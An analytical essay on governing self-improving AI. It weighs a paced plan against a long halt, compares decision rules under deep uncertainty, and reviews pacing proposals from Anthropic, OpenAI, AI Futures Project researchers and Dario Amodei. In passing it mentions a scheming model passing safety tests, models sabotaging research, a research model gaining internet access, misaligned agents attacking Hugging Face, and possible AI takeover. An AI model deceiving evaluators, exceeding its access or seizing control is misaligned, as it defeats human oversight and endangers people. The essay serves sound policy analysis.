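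Plan A may look better than its rivals partly because its scenario assumes a wiser US government. Alexander explains that in Plan A, the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country pursues its own interests. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the United States tries to negotiate but refuses to let China check US compliance, so the talks fail. The endings therefore reflect differences in the government's judgment as well as in policy. A fairer test would give every plan the same government, perhaps one that makes the right decision two-thirds of the time.

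Ngo calls the result "selective optimism" and finds it hard to tell which parts of the story are goals and which are there for realism. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch announcement pointed out that the scenario leaves out the possibility that the government might take over AI companies if the public came to fear them that much.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* acknowledges that the plan should have separated description from recommendation better. Its authors have published a list of the plan's assumptions, and argue that most policy papers are worse because they avoid saying anything definite about the future. More fundamentally, Krier doubts the value of one big plan drawn up in advance, since governments usually write strategies that keep their options open. Kokotajlo agrees that people will muddle through, but thinks they will do it better if they have planned, as armies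 do. Larsen has asked other people to write equally detailed scenarios for rival plans. Those scenarios would do more than any list of assumptions to correct the group's bias towards its own plan.

### What if self-improvement stalls?

Plan A is meant for a world on the verge of an intelligence explosion. If AI progress is about to slow down on its own, governments would pay for inspections, restrict research and risk a diplomatic crisis to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. Mowshowitz says that anyone who expects such a slowdown should oppose the plan. Alexander concedes that if the world is heading for only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

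The mistake would do more harm in some parts of the plan than in others. A ceiling on AI capability would do little harm if AI would never have reached it, while inspectors and secure data centers would cost the same either way. Governments could also drop the ceiling once it was clear that progress had slowed, but it may not become clear. In the feedback model, progress can look fast for years while each doubling takes longer than the last, and under a slowdown nobody would be running the experiment that could settle the question.

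The plan could create the danger it is meant to prevent. Tom Davidson calls this the "dry tinder" problem. During the slowdown, the world keeps building data centers but restricts AI's use of them for research. If the agreement then collapsed, companies could suddenly use all that computing power to improve AI. A shortage of compute might have prevented an intelligence explosion in 2030, but that shortage would be over by 2038.

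Larsen estimates that cutting research compute to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. If the same relationship holds in the other direction, ten times as much compute would shorten an 18-month intelligence explosion to about three months. Kokotajlo thinks a broken agreement could leave developers with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they started with.

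Plan A includes the power to destroy new data centers, but this remedy works only if a government is willing to use it. A government might hesitate, because by 2038 the AI in those data centers would be doing much of the world's work and funding the incomes of people who no longer had jobs. Larsen mentions a simpler option, which is to slow AI by limiting the supply of chips. That would leave less computing power for rapid self-improvement, and inspectors would find it easier to count chips than to judge research. It would also reduce the growth that makes Plan A attractive.

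### Openness against security

Under Plan A, companies would publish their research methods but also need excellent security to stop spies, criminals and the AI itself from moving models out of approved sites. A comment on *AI 2040* points out that these aims conflict. It argues that if thoughtful people can defend either one, governments should prefer policies they can reverse, and that publishing a method can't be reversed.

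Openness and security conflict less than they seem to, because a company can publish how it trained a model and still guard the model's weights. Openness also has large benefits. Outsiders could look for hidden biases and dangerous shortcuts, safety researchers could build on one another's work, and each government could see whether the other was cheating.

However, published methods would help anyone with hidden chips. The project estimates that a secret program using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Free access to the best training methods should make that easier, so the estimate is reassuring only to the extent that it already accounts for this. The reversibility part of the objection is harder to answer. A government could first share methods only with inspectors and safety researchers, and publish them later if that went well, but the public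 would then have to trust those few people.

### Would a longer delay be better?

Supporters of Plan S think Plan A still goes too fast. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, according to Mowshowitz, but doubts it would work. He expects people who rely on AI for alignment research to settle on wrong answers and press on because they want to. He hopes that trying Plan A would produce enough alarming evidence to make leaders switch to Plan S.

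The rule for a halt, "don't train stronger AI", is also simpler and easier to check than "train stronger AI only when it is safe". The second rule requires regulators to keep making difficult judgments for years, under pressure from companies with a lot of money at stake. Lifland agrees that a mistaken decision to continue is more likely under Plan A.

Alexander prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because agreements don't last. He notes that the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades before they expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He adds that a secret project also gains time, that training dangerous AI gets cheaper every year, and that the world remains exposed to pandemics and nuclear war while it waits. If an agreement fails after three years, researchers will have had much more help from better AI under Plan A than under Plan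 S.

Lifland thinks there is a 35% to 40% chance that an agreement would dissolve or weaken badly within five years, which is roughly equivalent to a steady risk of 9% a year. At that rate, a ten-year plan would have a 39% chance of finishing under a working agreement, and a 25-year halt would have about a 10% chance.

The table shows how the choice depends on this risk. It uses Kokotajlo's 15% chance of catastrophe for a completed Plan A and Lifland's 75% for a race, which is assumed to follow any breakdown. The 5% chance of catastrophe after a completed 25-year halt is invented.

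| Yearly risk that the agreement fails | Catastrophe under a ten-year Plan A | Catastrophe under a 25-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 52% | 68% |
| 3% | 31% | 42% |
| 1% | 21% | 21% |
| 0.2% | 16% | 8% |

With these figures, the longer delay is better only if the agreement has less than about a 1% chance of failing each year. The calculation undervalues both plans because it leaves out safety work done before a breakdown, and it ignores the conditions that would make a breakdown of Plan A more dangerous. It also assumes that the agreement is equally likely to fail under either plan. Lifland guesses that better AI would help maintain an agreement, for example by improving inspections, though he isn't confident of it. Supporters of a halt worry that it would make an agreement harder to maintain, because a world full of AI as capable as top human experts would be close to superintelligence,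 and every government would know it.

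## How can one choose when the probabilities are disputed?

The choice between a ten-year Plan A and a 25-year halt depended on how likely an agreement is to fail each year, and people can't agree on that number. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. Recursive self-improvement raises all three disagreements. Researchers dispute whether the feedback will accelerate or fade, their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe range from well under 1% to 75%, and they differ on how to weigh living people against later generations.

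An invented example shows how much the answer can depend on the rule one uses. Suppose that making superintelligence safe will be either easy or hard, and nobody knows which. A government can let developers race, pace them or halt them. The table gives each result a score from 0, for a catastrophe, to 100, for a fast transition that goes well.

| | Safety is easy | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 |
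| Pace | 85 | 20 |
| Halt | 30 | 50 |

Pacing delays the benefits but leaves some chance of success if safety is hard. A halt scores higher if safety is hard than if it is easy. This assumes that visible danger helps countries keep to a halt, and that a halt that seems pointless leads to cheating and conflict.

### Three rules, three answers

To compare expected values, call the chance that safety is easy *p*:

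- Race: 100*p*
- Pace: 85*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 65*p*
- Halt: 30*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 − 20*p*

Racing has a higher expected value than pacing when 100*p* > 20 + 65*p*, or when *p* is above 20/35 (about 0.57). Pacing has a higher expected value than halting when 20 + 65*p* > 50 − 20*p*, or when *p* is above 30/85 (about 0.35). Expected value therefore favors racing above 0.57, pacing between 0.35 and 0.57, and halting below 0.35.

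The LessWrong post *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* calls expected-value reasoning "virtually useless" when uncertainty is deep. That goes too far. Two officials who put *p* at 0.7 and 0.9 don't need to settle their dispute, because both estimates favor racing. If they put it at 0.3 and 0.6, their estimates favor different choices, so they have to settle the dispute before expected value can help them.

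The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, whatever the probabilities. The worst scores are 0 for racing, 20 for pacing and 30 for halting, so the choice under maximin is to halt.

Minimax regret is based on how much one loses by guessing wrong. This loss, called regret, is the gap between the result one gets and the best result one could have had. If safety is easy, the best score is 100, so pacing has a regret of 100 − 85 = 15. If safety is hard, the best score is 50, so pacing has a regret of 50 − 20 = 30.

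| | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Pace | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Halt | 70 | 0 | 70 |

This rule selects pacing because pacing has the smallest maximum regret. The rule is appealing because it counts both ways of being wrong. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists them for a proposed treaty to halt frontier AI. Countries risk human extinction if they wrongly refuse to sign. If they wrongly sign, they lose economic, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind any country that cheats or stays out.

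### How fragile are the verdicts?

Each row of the next table changes one score and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Race above 0.57, pace from 0.35 to 0.57, halt below | Halt | Pace |
| Halting scores 15 instead of 30 if safety is easy | Race above 0.57, pace from 0.30 to 0.57, halt below | Pace | Pace |
| Pacing scores 70 instead of 85 if safety is easy | Race above 0.42, halt below | Halt | Pace |
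| Racing scores 25 instead of 0 if safety is hard | Race above 0.26, halt below | Halt | Race |

These changes are all plausible. Someone might lower the score for halting because they expect many people to die waiting for cures, or raise the score for racing because they think a misaligned AI could leave people alive. When pacing scores 70, it doesn't have the highest expected value at any probability, but it is still the minimax regret choice.

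The choice under minimax regret can also depend on options that nobody would take. Adding a reckless race, which scores 140 if safety is easy and −100 if it is hard, raises the best possible score in the easy case to 140. The largest regret from pacing then rises to 55, while the largest regret from an ordinary race stays at 50. The rule now selects the ordinary race, even though the scores for racing and pacing have not changed.

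Maximin has a more obvious weakness, which is that it can be too cautious. In the original example, it selects halting even if safety is 99% likely to be easy, when racing has an expected score of 99 and halting about 30. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, says maximin's choices are often too conservative. Maximin may also fail to select any option, because if a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could wipe out humanity during a halt, extinction is the worst case for every option. In practice, someone has to decide which bad cases are too unlikely to count. Gan does this by requiring a guarantee to hold only for levels of safety-research productivity that the regulator can't rule out.

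Climate researchers have also combined the rules. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses expected value for uncertain numbers within each model but doesn't assign probabilities to the models themselves. It then picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models. A similar method might work for self-improving AI. Economists could calculate expected values separately for a model in which progress accelerates and one in which it fades, then compare the regrets without agreeing on which model is right.

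### Testing a policy against many futures

At RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed a method called robust decision making. They replaced the question of what the long-term future will bring with the question of what people can do today that fits their long-term interests. A robust policy does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. The method has four steps:

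1. People list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the ways they would measure success, and how all of these might affect one another.
2. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each of which pairs a policy with one possible future. (Özcan and colleagues wrote five by hand.)
3. The computer searches for futures in which the policy does much worse than an alternative.
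4. People revise the policy and run it again.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on global economic development and the environment over the 21st century. RAND experts stood in for groups with different opinions, and the team judged policies by four sets of values. No fixed policy did well in every case. The team settled on an adjustable policy that set environmental targets for the next ten years and changed its measures annually to meet them, unless the cost became too high. The experts then invented surprises to test it. It still failed in a few futures, so the team described the bet a government would be making if it did not guard against them.

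The earlier example can show the method on a small scale if we test every value of *p* from 0 to 1 and call a policy acceptable when its expected score is within 15 points of the best. Racing is acceptable when *p* is above 0.29, halting when it is below 0.53, and pacing when it is above 0.18. Pacing is acceptable over the widest range, but it fails when safety is almost certainly hard, because developers keep going anyway.

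A revised policy could start by pacing, test the AI partway through, and halt if the test indicates that safety is hard. Suppose the test is right 90% of the time in either case, and a late halt scores five points less than an immediate one. The average scores are then:

- If safety is easy: 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 25 = 79
- If safety is hard: 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 20 = 42.5

This policy is acceptable for any *p* up to 0.91. It has the highest expected value when *p* is between 0.13 and 0.67, and its largest regret is only 21. It also has the highest worst-case average score, although a strict pessimist would assume that the test gives the wrong answer, which leaves a score of 20, and would still halt at once. So a good test does more to settle the dispute than any choice of rule. But at *p* = 0.5, the test must be right at least 71% of the time to improve on ordinary pacing. If a scheming model always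 passed the test, the revised policy would be no different from ordinary pacing.

No published study appears to have applied the full method to advanced AI. The LessWrong post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes doing so, and its author knows of nobody who has. The post suggests that think tanks test their plans in tens of thousands of simulated futures, group the failures, and decide in advance which events should trigger a change of plan. One example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where the right response might depend on whether the chip factories survive, what the United States has stockpiled and who is president. The post also warns that if many think tanks adapt the same model, they may all miss the same dangers.

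A bigger difficulty is that there is no accepted simulation of self-improving AI. If a model leaves out deception, running it more times will never reveal which policies fail because of deception. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, stresses that the computation is meant to improve decisions, not predictions, but it can still test a policy only against futures that someone has thought to include.

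In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea without a simulation. They recommend measures that would be useful whether powerful AI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as government expertise, better tests of AI and ways for countries to cooperate. These measures are sensible, but choosing them is the easy part, since a government could adopt them all and still not know whether to race, pace or halt.

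### When does a pause keep options open?

The revised policy does well because it postpones a decision until more information arrives. Economists call the benefit of being able to wait "option value". It depends on whether people can undo their actions and whether they learn anything by waiting.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, studies this with a two-period model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that fully adopting an AI system brings a gain of 1 per period if it is harmless and a net loss of 2 if it is harmful, and that there is a 25% chance it is harmful.

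If people can withdraw the system, they should adopt it at once. They gain 2 over the two periods if it is harmless, and if it is harmful they lose 2 in the first period and then withdraw it, so the average is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. If they can't withdraw it, the harm continues in the second period and the average falls to 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.5. Waiting one period is then better if they learn in the meantime whether the system is harmful, because they can decide not to adopt it if it is, which gives an average of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75.

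But Gans assumes learning by doing, so in his model the chance of discovering harm equals the share of full adoption. The table shows the best choice in each case and its average value.

| | Harm shows up only in use | Harm shows up with time alone |
|---|---|---|
| People can undo adoption | Adopt fully at once (1) | Adopt fully at once (1) |
| People can't undo adoption | Adopt three-quarters, then the rest if nothing goes wrong (0.53) | Wait one period (0.75) |

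Waiting is the best choice only in the bottom right. In the bottom left, people learn nothing by waiting a period and are left with an average of just 0.25. If adoption is reversible, even a pessimist may want to go ahead. With a 40% chance of harm, the first period brings an average loss of 0.2, but it also lets people learn whether to continue, and that knowledge is worth 0.6 in the second.

A pause on self-improving AI therefore preserves options if the danger is irreversible and researchers can learn about it from existing models, but loses options if they can learn only from stronger ones. A pause can also use up the leader's margin over its rivals, which the leader might need more later. The delay is also irreversible for people who die before the benefits arrive.

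Gans is mostly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, where society can observe the damage and respond. His argument for learning through use doesn't apply to a catastrophe, since there would be no second period in which to use the lesson. It may still support small tests with survivable failures. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its website, but it can't recall the underlying model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

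Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) take the opposite view in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, where they assume that we learn by waiting. The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then speed up. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the gains, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, which is the reverse of what usually happens.

A long period without disaster can also mislead people. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, treat research as irreversible because people cannot unlearn, for example, how to build a bomb. In their worst case for a regulator that only taxes risky research, nothing goes wrong for a long time and the developer becomes just optimistic enough to continue, although the regulator, with the same information, would have stopped. The damage to society has no limit unless the regulator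 sets a fixed cap on research. Below the cap, they would charge the developer a flat fee but no tax on additional research, so that it can respond freely to bad news.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence and to preserve as many long-term choices as it can. They don't advise it to try to win the race or to slow it. But the speed of AI development affects which choices remain, so a government may not be able to stay neutral about speed for long.

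### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Choosing by expected value can lead to strange conclusions when a very unlikely outcome would matter enormously. Suppose one project is certain to save a million people, and another has a one-in-10^15 chance of saving 10^30 future lives. The second project has an expected value of 10^15 lives, a billion times that of the first, and its supporters could raise the figure further by assuming an even larger future. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward.

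Sarma and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem in AI policy. People often argue that preparing too little for powerful AI is worse than preparing too much. Taken to extremes, this argument can justify almost any spending on precautions, since there is always some remote disaster that a little more might prevent. The losses from caution are also easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions never pursued.

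One remedy is to cap the value of any outcome. If no future can be worth more than 10^12 lives, the long shot is worth only a thousandth of a life. But near the cap, saving more people adds almost no value, which is hard to defend.

Another approach is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. This works badly for risks that repeat. If a laboratory makes 10,000 decisions that each carry a one-in-two-million chance of catastrophe, it could ignore each one even though the total risk is about 0.5%. To avoid this, the threshold would have to apply to the whole series of decisions, and it isn't obvious where a series begins or ends.

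It also helps to ask where a tiny probability came from. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a chance of one in 10^15 from one in 10^20, or show that the project isn't as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it. This is a good reason to distrust the calculation, but not to assume that the chances of causing and preventing the disaster exactly cancel out.

The case for caution about self-improving AI doesn't depend on probabilities this small. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 means about 30 million expected deaths among eight billion people, without counting future generations. That is roughly half the number of people who die in a year. Christiano's 10% chance of a takeover within a year is the kind of probability people ordinarily insure against. Tiny probabilities matter more when one person asks how much difference their own career or vote would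 make.

### Arguments that reverse the answer

A calculation can also go wrong because it leaves out something important. In the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) compares this to a hiker who works out how much water to carry and then finds that the compass needle has come loose. A crucial consideration is one that would overturn the conclusion instead of just adjusting it.

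Such considerations can reverse the answer repeatedly. Bostrom's example is whether to fund nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom. It could bring better medicine and clean energy, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also produce terrible weapons. If responsible people hold back because of that danger, irresponsible ones will build it, so responsible people should fund it. But if they are already ahead, more money only leaves less time to prepare. However, nobody will prepare seriously until a large project begins, and a project that starts early would take longer, leaving more time to prepare. Finally, if superintelligence arrived first, it might deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, which is a reason to wait.

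Arguments for pausing AI can turn into arguments against it in much the same way. A pause gives safety researchers more time, but they may learn more from a stronger model, and chips that accumulate during the pause could speed up development once it ends. Bostrom's advice has depended on the question he was asking. In 2014 he thought it would probably be better if AI arrived a little more slowly than it otherwise would. In his 2026 paper on timing, he found cases in which people alive today would gain from hurrying.

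If new considerations could reverse the conclusion again, even a convincing argument deserves less confidence than it seems to. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a pause is right, but thinks there is a 40% chance that some undiscovered consideration will reverse the answer. Their confidence in a pause should then be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. If the chance of a reversal were 50%, their confidence should be 50%, however convincing the original argument was.

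Bostrom suggests several partial remedies. People can avoid hasty, irreversible steps, look harder for missing considerations, and change their estimates less than a striking new argument seems to warrant. They can also pursue intermediate goals that are easy to recognize and likely to be good in most cases, such as international peace and faster progress on controlling AI. He is unsure whether economic growth is good or bad. By this kind of reasoning, even an Oxford secretary who sets up a useful mailing list for computer scientists might be doing harm by slightly speeding up AI.

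The advice to avoid irreversible steps favors caution, but not always a pause. Letting a rival take the lead may be irreversible too, and so is every death that would have been prevented without the delay. Looking for more considerations also takes time and has no clear stopping point. Bostrom suggests trying "a little bit of" each of his suggestions, which seems about right.

### Disagreement about values

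More evidence might show whether safety is hard, but not what people should care about. Someone who takes an impersonal view might score a halt at 95 instead of 50 if safety is hard, because a halt preserves the chance of a long future. The minimax-regret choice then changes from pacing to halting, since the largest regret from pacing rises to 75 while the largest regret from halting stays at 70. Halting has the highest expected value whenever *p* is below about 0.58.

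A single person may also be unsure which moral view is right, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. One response is to treat this like any other uncertainty and calculate an expected value across the views. But the view with the largest stakes then tends to determine the result, which is the same problem that tiny probabilities raise. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a view on which eight billion lives are at stake, and 1% confident in one on which 10^16 future lives are. The second view's expected stakes are 10^14 lives, more than ten thousand times those of the first.

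Bostrom suggests imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Delegates for people alive today might accept a longer pause in AI development if the others agreed to spend heavily on treatments for aging. Both sides would gain, since people who age more slowly lose less by waiting.

But the parliament needs voting rules, and the result may depend on them. Under simple majority rule, the delegates for one view could ignore all the others if they held 51% of the seats. If every view had a veto, a view's only delegate could block everything. Bostrom says the parliament is only a metaphor and may not be exactly the right way to think about the problem. The parliament also represents one person's doubts, and two people who disagree about ethics would disagree about how many seats each view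 should get.

Robust decision making avoids allocating seats by scoring each policy separately under every set of values and looking for one that does fairly well under all of them, though there may not be one. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) take a less demanding approach in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They ask in which direction the prospect of superintelligence should shift whatever balance someone already strikes between goals. For example, people who care mainly about their own families and people who care about the distant future both have reason to put more weight on AI safety and on cooperation between countries, because both could lose everything if the transition went badly. The approach works only where different values call for the same change. It supports putting more effort into safety, but it doesn't settle whether a pause should last one year or twenty.

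## What conditions for going ahead have been proposed?

Anyone who wants to put conditions on self-improving AI has to decide what triggers them, what they restrict, who checks that developers comply, and how much delay they are worth. By December 2026, AI companies, their employees, outside researchers and members of Congress had proposed answers. The companies' own rules largely let them set the pace, while the strictest proposal would halt frontier development worldwide.

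### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research that Anthropic can reach in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

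Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Suppose more chips and better methods each normally triple effective compute in a year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, which Anthropic would have to achieve in a single year. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough.

It is hard to tell when a company has crossed such a line, as the wide margin of error in METR's October estimate shows. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking it had not.

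On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that expectations matter because, by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past noticed an acceleration only after it happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision.

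Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and public risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic calls its more specific safety goals public targets on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments.

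Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if only the careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has made some further commitments that apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

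### OpenAI's ratings and pauses

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A High rating calls for stronger security but not a pause. The next level, "Critical", covers AI that fully automates AI research, or that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, includes tests for the High level.

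OpenAI has since changed its rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that new monitoring was adding about 20% to the company's compute costs. According to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause that month in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

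OpenAI's September pause shows that a leading company can stop its most important work for eleven days and still compete. But OpenAI paused in response to an incident and decided for itself when to resume. A company can't rely on its own pauses for protection if it notices a problem too late or decides too soon that it has fixed one.

### Asking for a brake

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urging Washington to back work with other countries on ways to control the speed of automated AI research. They warned that AI capabilities could soon outrun people's ability to understand or control them, while competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the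 US for a way to pace AI*, also lists Google and Meta among the signers' employers.

The letter calls for the ability to slow down, but not for a slowdown itself. This probably made it easier to sign for people who disagree about when to slow down. The letter also doesn't specify what mechanism would provide that ability.

About a week later, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project suggested four options for US regulation:

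1. The government temporarily forbids companies to improve their frontier models, including those they use only internally. One way to enforce this is to make them spend all their compute on serving customers.
2. Companies must spend a minimum share of their compute on customers, such as 70%, and another on safety research, such as 25%.
3. Companies may use a model for AI research only if they finished training it some months earlier, perhaps nine.
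4. Companies must keep the risk they impose below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors.

The group would start with the simplest option and move toward options that are harder to carry out but better if done well. It would use either the second or the third, not both.

The second option leaves at most 5% of compute for everything else, including research that makes models more capable. A company might try to evade this limit by calling its capability research "safety". To discourage that, auditors would require it to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety compute, so its rivals could use any discoveries. The government would also measure the models' capabilities and adjust the minimum shares if progress was too fast or too slow. Gan's analysis suggests that fixed shares give more control over the length of the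 delay than over the level of danger.

One advantage of a nine-month lag is that it automatically becomes stricter as progress speeds up. If progress doubles in speed, a nine-month-old model is twice as far behind the newest one, so researchers give up more of the speedup when it is greatest. The lag also gives people time to study a model before it can sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor.

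The risk limit comes closest to what the group cares about. A company could earn permission to go faster by showing that its methods were safe, or choose a safer algorithm that needed ten times as much compute. But a company that stayed at the limit of 1% a month for a year would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe (1 − 0.99^12). With three such companies and independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 30%.

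### Capping research compute at 15%

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes a more detailed version of the compute limits. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model it used and whether the results fed into training. It would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check.

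In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capability research, 19% on customers and 4% on other research, including safety. Most of the rest is idle or runs programs that watch for misuse. A cap would limit the share for capability research to 15%. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to put a more durable agreement in place.

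Capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research slows that research only temporarily, because the company's total compute keeps growing. Lowering the share from 64% to 15% leaves capability research with less than a quarter of its former compute. If total compute triples every year, as Kwa says it does, that research regains its original amount after about 16 months. To restrict it for longer, the government would have to keep lowering the cap or limit the supply of chips.

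Much also depends on how auditors sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean would count anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and they would count conversations with customers if the company trains on them. This closes some obvious loopholes, but it could also discourage useful safety work. For example, work on a better way to make a model follow instructions would use up part of the 15%. Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

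### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei now wants to slow down too. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that a similar group could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

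He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well.

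Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that the AI industry shouldn't police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

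*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) partly answers that objection by asking for legislation on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and the overall pace of AI. Under this legislation, the government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas.

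The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic is starting with 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of the pressure on the company to keep up in the AI race.

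Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to at least January. It used the time to improve security, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Parekh (2026) adds in *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

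### Where Lifland disagrees

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports the risk assessments, testing, evaluators and government power to block models. He also favors waiting periods but wants longer ones. His group's model estimates how much each step would delay two milestones.

| Step | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all office work |
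|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians of wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The wait would achieve less if companies could avoid it by calling an update minor.

In the model, the six-week delay to pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the company has better methods when training begins. Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a delay can shrink a company's lead without slowing the field much.

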